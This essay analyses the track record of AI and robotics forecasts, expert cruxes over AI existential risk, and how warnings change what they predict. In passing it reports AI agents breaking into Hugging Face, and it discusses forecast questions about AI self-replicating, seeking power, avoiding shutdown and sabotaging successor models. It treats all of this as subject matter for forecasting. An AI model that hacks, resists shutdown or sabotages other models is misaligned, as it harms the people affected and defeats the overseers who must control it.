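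Brooks's predictions about household robots have mostly held up too. He thought that a robot that could get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter, would not be demonstrated before 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he says that this still hasn't happened and that companies film their humanoids in tidy rooms resembling film sets. Figure's trials in 30 unfamiliar houses weaken his complaint about tidy rooms, though folding towels in a house is easier than getting around all of it. Brooks also predicted that robots that could help frail people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed would not be in use before 2028. He already counts this as correct because he hasn't seen a robot do even one of those jobs reliably.

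Brooks's forecasts have also been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. The clearest case of excessive pessimism is his prediction that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between points of their choice in a major city before 2032. Waymo was running a very similar service in San Francisco by the end of 2024. Brooks admits that it came eight years early but doesn't count his forecast as a plain error, because people still help the cars remotely.

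Waymo's driverless cars still rely on human help. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, they encountered more than 7,000 dead traffic lights. The cars can treat these as stop signs, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the staff couldn't keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. The service is driverless for a passenger on an ordinary day, but it can't yet manage without people.

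Brooks thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall. He expected a conversational program with long-term memory of its dealings with a person to be in use by 2025, but at the start of 2026 he judged that nobody had built a good one. He thought electric cars might reach 30% of American sales as early as 2027, but in 2025 their share was under 8.5%. He did not foresee how fast the use of one piece of complicated hardware, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, would grow. It had been launched 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later.

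Brooks's record is good, but the form of his predictions makes it look better than it is. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or never, so a pessimist can be right nearly every time by choosing cautious dates. He also gives no probabilities, so his predictions can't be given a Brier score, and he judges them himself. He deserves credit for publishing his errors every year, which hardly any of the executives have done.

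The next good test comes at the end of 2027. LEAP asked what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide that year, and the median expert said 7.3%. Mayland simply assumed that the 0.27% share of late 2024 would double every year:

0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% in 2027

0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17% in 2030

He thinks the experts gave too little weight to regulation and to the work of expanding city by city. If he is right about 2027, extrapolating the trend will again have been more accurate than expert judgement.

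### Jobs by 2025

In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked 1,896 experts whether robots and AI would displace more jobs than they created by 2025; 48% said yes and 52% said no. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites several studies that found AI's overall effect on employment was still small in 2025, though others suggest that firms were hiring fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to it. The experts who predicted a net loss of jobs were therefore wrong, at least about the date.

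Like the YouGov and Cybernews figures, the 48% is a share of people. Treated as a probability, it would score 0.23, slightly better than a coin toss at 0.25. But if everyone had been certain, 48% of them would score 1 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.48, which is far worse than if they had all given a 50% chance.

The majority's success is weak evidence about the years after 2025. Someone could have answered no because they believed new jobs always replace old ones, or because they expected the machines not to be ready until 2035. The deadline also fell just before AI agents became able to do long pieces of work alone.

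### Late for software, early for robots?

Recent results fit fairly well with the idea that people expect advances in software too late and in robots too early, though this may not be a general rule. AI solved a Millennium problem and won olympiad gold sooner than most panellists expected, while self-driving cars and household robots were not ready by the dates forecast.

The sample is too small and uneven to establish such a rule. The software forecasts come mainly from panels with nothing to sell, while many of the robot forecasts come from executives raising money. The apparent difference between software and robots could therefore be a difference between researchers and people promoting their companies. Hassabis was also promoting a company, and his forecast was nearly right, but he is a single case.

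The forecasts were also made at different times. Nearly all the software forecasts that were too late date from 2022 to 2026, a period of unusually fast progress, while Simon's forecast and others of his time were much too early. The mistakes aren't independent either. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have got all four of the tournament's AI questions wrong for that reason, so those four errors count as little more than one. Most of the 18 failed predictions about cars rested on the same belief, that the remaining rare situations on the road would be easy to handle.

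There are exceptions in both directions. The 421 forecasters overestimated how good AI would be at fixing software, and Brooks expected driverless taxis to arrive in San Francisco later than they did. *AI 2027* has also predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred so far.

As Narayanan expected, software has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. A robot has to cope with stairs and broken traffic lights, and studying each failure takes time and money. This gives some reason, beyond the past record, to expect the gap to last for a while. Robot makers' dates should therefore be treated as optimistic, while the panels' dates for purely mental work may still be too late. If both corrections are right, the period in which very capable software still needs people to do its physical work will be longer than these forecasts imply.

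AI could also end this pattern by speeding up robotics research, and a forecaster who added ten years to every robot prediction would then be wrong.

### Decades ahead

Most of these forecasts were for less than ten years ahead, while the important ones about AI are for 25 or 75 years ahead. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found few that were clear enough to score, and too little evidence to show how well people can forecast that far ahead.

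Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, later published one of the few careful tests of long-range forecasts. He and his colleagues had asked experts in 1988 and 1997 to make forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. So experts can predict some things about the distant future, at least when those things change slowly.

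Experts forecasting nuclear proliferation have one important advantage over those forecasting a machine takeover, because they have precedents. Several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, and experts could study why they had and why others hadn't. Nobody has seen machines take over a society, or people live for a century beside machines more capable than themselves.

Scoring won't help much with such an event. If people survive to 2100, the tournament's median estimates for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%, will score:

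Superforecasters: 0.0038² ≈ 0.00001

Specialists: 0.03² = 0.0009

Both are almost perfect, although one group put the danger eight times as high as the other did. Survival would be very weak evidence for the lower figure, because the chance of survival would be 97% even if the specialists were exactly right.

So far, accuracy about the near future has not helped to identify whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk and found no significant relationship. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

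More questions will be resolved in 2030 and may reveal a connection, but only if they are well chosen. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that short-run forecasts help with judging distant dangers only when they concern events that come before those dangers. Predicting whether AI will win an olympiad medal tests how well a forecaster understands the pace at which AI learns mathematics. It is a much poorer test of whether they can predict if people would notice a system seeking power, or stop it in time.

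## Why do forecasters disagree, and what could settle it early?

We won't know until 2100 which forecasters were right, and accuracy on near-term questions hasn't yet shown whose long-run estimates to trust. Another approach is to ask forecasters who disagree what would change their minds. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's view of a larger question. If two sides share a crux whose answer will be known by 2030, they could settle part of their dispute 70 years before 2100.

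### Eleven against eleven

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough search for such questions. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

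The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is narrower than Carlsmith's definition. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4.

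Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real examples. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that this difference follows from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to argue against the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. This reply would be more convincing if superforecasters had a better record on AI, where they have tended to expect too little progress.

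### A dispute about dates

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes. These included AI causing extinction, halving the population, or lowering average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance of a bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
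| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The concerned group expected the danger to come soon or not at all, while the sceptics spread the risk over centuries. The rows don't add up exactly because the medians come from different people.

The institute also asked when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. That is machine dominance, though some participants didn't think it would necessarily be bad. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Only three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", so most expected machines to end up in charge eventually. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they can't represent experts in general, but the sceptics seem less confident of permanent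 human control than their 0.12% estimate suggests.

Both groups saw about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The sceptics therefore had to explain what would happen in the following 350 years. They thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use such AI widely or might find it too expensive. Their median estimate of the chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely deployed was about 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Slow progress in robotics is a good reason to expect decades of delay, but hardly a reason to expect centuries.

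### What would change their minds?

The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event by 2030 and the risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it happened. The table gives the median estimates. At the start of the project, the groups had put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and 0.1%.

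| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
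| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven said the result wouldn't affect their estimate at all. Trusting one's peers is reasonable if they would change their minds only after learning something important. But that still leaves open what evidence would change the peers' minds.

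The best shared crux was the one about METR, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each side, by only about one percentage point out of nearly 23. Most of the narrowing would come from a negative result, which would reassure the concerned group. A positive result would multiply the sceptics' median forecast by ten but leave the concerned group's at 25%. Some concerned participants would take a positive result as a sign that dangerous AI was close, while others would be relieved that evaluators had noticed in time.

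Some much-discussed questions were useless as cruxes. Knowing whether American growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government would require testing before AI systems were released, had no value for the median person in either group. The groups disagreed strongly about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, with median forecasts of 43% and 2%. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 considered it a bad sign, eight a good one, and four thought it made no difference. It would show that AI was powerful, and perhaps that people could control it well enough to profit from it.

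### Which cruxes have come due?

The mathematical question now appears to have an answer, because in September 2026 an AI system solved Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems on the question's list. In 2023 the sceptics thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group did. Neither group expected it to change their view of the risk much, so the advance has left their disagreement almost unchanged.

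The question about disabling an AI has been partly answered. It counts hacking as power-seeking, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then paused some training, but a temporary pause may not count as trying to disable a system. If it does, the forecasters' 2023 answers imply estimates of 30% and 0.2%, still a 150-fold difference.

In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, the podcaster Liron Shapira says that METR investigated the break-in. The METR crux requires more than a break-in, because an evaluator would have to conclude that AI can also replicate itself and successfully resist being switched off.

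The concerned group wanted to know the opinions of five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano. In November 2026, Christiano put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). This forecast is conditional, so it doesn't show how his overall estimate has changed, but it is no evidence that the estimate has halved. If fewer than three of the five researchers have halved their estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median should rise to about 32%.

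All these figures record what people in 2023 thought they would later believe. The institute could ask the same 22 people again now to find out whether the sceptics do respond to real examples.

### What a crux is worth

A forecaster who thinks a sign would be alarming has to find its absence somewhat reassuring. Suppose someone puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10%. They think there is a 30% chance of seeing a certain warning sign by 2030, and they would raise their estimate to 22% if they saw it. If the sign doesn't appear, their estimate must fall to:

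(0.10 − 0.30 × 0.22) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 4.9%

The average of 22% and 4.9%, weighted by how likely each is, is then 10%. If the forecaster planned to stay at 10% when no sign appeared, their average future estimate would be 13.6%. They would be expecting their estimate to rise on average, so they should raise it today.

One simple way to value a crux is to ask how far it would move the estimate on average:

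0.30 × 12 + 0.70 × 5.1 ≈ 7.2 percentage points

A more dramatic sign can be less useful to watch for if it is unlikely to appear. If an event would raise the estimate from 10% to 90% but had only a 1% chance of happening, it would move the estimate by 1.6 points on average, counting the small fall if it didn't happen. So a list of the most frightening things AI might do is a poor guide to what researchers should watch.

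Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would move the estimate by 18 points on average, so the sign in the example is worth 40% of perfect knowledge on this measure. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure instead, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. On their measure, the sign is worth about 9.5% of perfect knowledge. That still compares well with the best questions in their study, since each participant's most valuable question had a median value of 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

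### Capability, diffusion and takeoff

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about AGI to three cruxes. The capability crux is whether today's methods can reach AGI with more computing power or researchers need new ideas. The diffusion crux is how quickly AI will transform the economy once it exists, where Narayanan and Kapoor differ most from the *AI 2027* team. The takeoff crux is how suddenly AI will improve, particularly when it does the research itself. Definitions and wording add to the confusion, and asking about the same milestone in a different way can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years. But the RAND team finds that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

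A debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo on 27 November 2026 involved all three cruxes. The host, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they disagreed mainly about takeoff. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Patel has shorter timelines than Erdil and, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put it at least most of a decade away.

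Erdil's dates have also moved. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil thought computers were about 30 years from doing every job that people can do remotely. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* attributes his caution to slow progress in acting independently, common sense and routine physical work, which he considered harder for machines than mathematics or programming. If "full automation" now covers at least every job that people can do remotely, Erdil's date is about 15 years earlier than it was. By the rule for cruxes, a forecaster who expects to keep moving a date earlier should move it now to where they expect it to end up.

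The start of 2029 will settle less of the dispute than it might seem. Suppose an observer thinks Erdil and Kokotajlo are equally likely to have the better model of AI progress, and treats Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%. If there has been no explosion by then, the observer's confidence in Erdil should rise to:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%

If there has been one, confidence in Kokotajlo should rise to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. The two men agreed that their difference wasn't huge and that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

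Their forecasts for 2027 offer an earlier test. According to Patel, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The laundry forecast is useful because physical work was one of Erdil's main reasons for caution. If robots can fold laundry at that speed by then, the case for a long delay between clever software and useful machines will be weaker.

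Resolving RAND's three cruxes would not settle who would be in charge. Two people could agree on every date and still disagree about whether AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people would coexist with them. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AI systems mostly seem nice. Good behaviour from systems that people can still retrain is weak evidence of how those systems would behave when people couldn't. Tests of how AI behaves when it believes it can escape correction would be more relevant, provided it didn't recognise them as tests.

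### Predicting what others will say

Some researchers avoid the wait by asking forecasters to predict other people's opinions. A panel can report its views in 2030 even if the underlying issue is still unsettled. This also lets researchers pay forecasters for accuracy on vague subjects, such as whether AI has transformed society.

The answers are easy to misread. LEAP asked its members what percentage of the panel would choose each of its scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the closest to reality in December 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after readers objected.

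A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. One expert might be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. A third might see a 40% chance that 57.5% will choose it and a 60% chance that nobody will. All three would predict an average share of 23%, but their probabilities of a majority are 0%, 23% and 40%.

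Even a correctly worded question about what a panel will believe rewards forecasters for anticipating the panel's shared mistakes. A forecaster who expects the panel to underestimate AI in 2030 scores best by giving the same underestimate. Such questions are useful for studying how opinion will change, but they can't show whether that opinion is right.

### Checking for contradictions

Forecasters can also look for contradictions in what they already believe. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. So the sceptics couldn't expect any crux to bring them close to the other side. AI Impacts' respondents would fail a different consistency check, because their dates for automating all tasks and all occupations are 56 years apart.

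The participants in the 2023 study couldn't fail the test of averages in the warning-sign example, because they said only how likely each event was and what they would think if it happened. The institute calculated what they would think if it didn't. Asking them for that figure separately would have revealed who had contradictory beliefs. This is easy and worth doing, but forecasters can pass the test and still be wrong, since estimates of 0.1% and 25% can each be consistent even though they can't both be right.

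### Asking the machines

AI systems may soon forecast better than people, at least over short periods. ForecastBench regularly compares their accuracy with a baseline that superforecasters set in 2024. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warns against making too much of this. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but its objections are sensible. The AI systems answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustments. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to information helps more than judgement. There are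 also many attempts. If 20 systems each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An AI that fairly wins a forecasting contest will have shown that it can answer questions whose answers are soon known. Nobody can yet check whether it is any better than people at estimating what will happen by 2100.

In November 2026, Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question about extinction or severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the range was 0% to 70%. When asked to choose the most likely cause from four options, the models picked loss of control over AI 88% of the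 time.

This agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the models learned from many of the same texts. In 18% of their explanations they mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have relied on them without saying so. Developers also shape what their models say about AI. The effect of such shared influences can be large. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, a made-up but plausible figure, the average of all 241 is only as informative as this many independent opinions:

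241 ÷ (1 + 240 × 0.5) ≈ 2

Two patterns in the answers are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their best guess but widened their range, mostly by raising the top. More capable models may capture something that weaker ones miss, or their training may differ in some other way. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist in models trained without the published ones. Until someone does that, the 10% mainly measures what people have written.

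### Warnings that work

A forecast can also change what it predicts, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. If people act on a warning, they may prevent the disaster and make the warning look wrong. Suppose a forecaster correctly puts the risk at 30% if nobody acts and 5% if governments do. Governments act on the warning, and the disaster doesn't happen. If a journalist remembers only the 30% and scores that, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), while a rival who said 1% gets 0.0001. The rival looks more accurate, even though following the rival's advice would have left the risk at 30%.

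Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates in 2023 were allowing for this effect, because they had seen people begin to take warnings seriously. A forecast can also increase the danger it describes. A government that believes its rival will have superintelligence by 2028 may speed up its own programme and cut back on safety tests, which would frighten the rival in turn.

A warning can change the outcome it predicts, so forecasters can give separate probabilities for what happens if people act on it and if they don't, as Christiano did by specifying that companies press ahead. But only one of those conditions will be met, so nobody can directly score the other forecast. Forecasters whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can also say that their warning prevented it.

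One of the sceptics in the 2023 study cited the Y2K bug as an example of fears with little bearing on reality. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that they would fail on 1 January 2000. Organisations spent years repairing them, and little went wrong. This could mean that the fears were exaggerated or that the repairs worked. Repair records help show which, because they identify programs that would have failed. Countries that prepared much less also had few serious problems, which suggests that the worst predictions were wrong even though many of the faults were real.

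AI companies could leave similar evidence. If a company delays a model because of a warning, it can record what its researchers found and keep a copy of the model for outsiders to test securely. If the outsiders find that the model would have sabotaged its successor, the warning was justified even though no disaster followed. Comparing companies that took precautions with those that didn't would also help, as long as failures at the less careful companies were small enough for people to survive and study.
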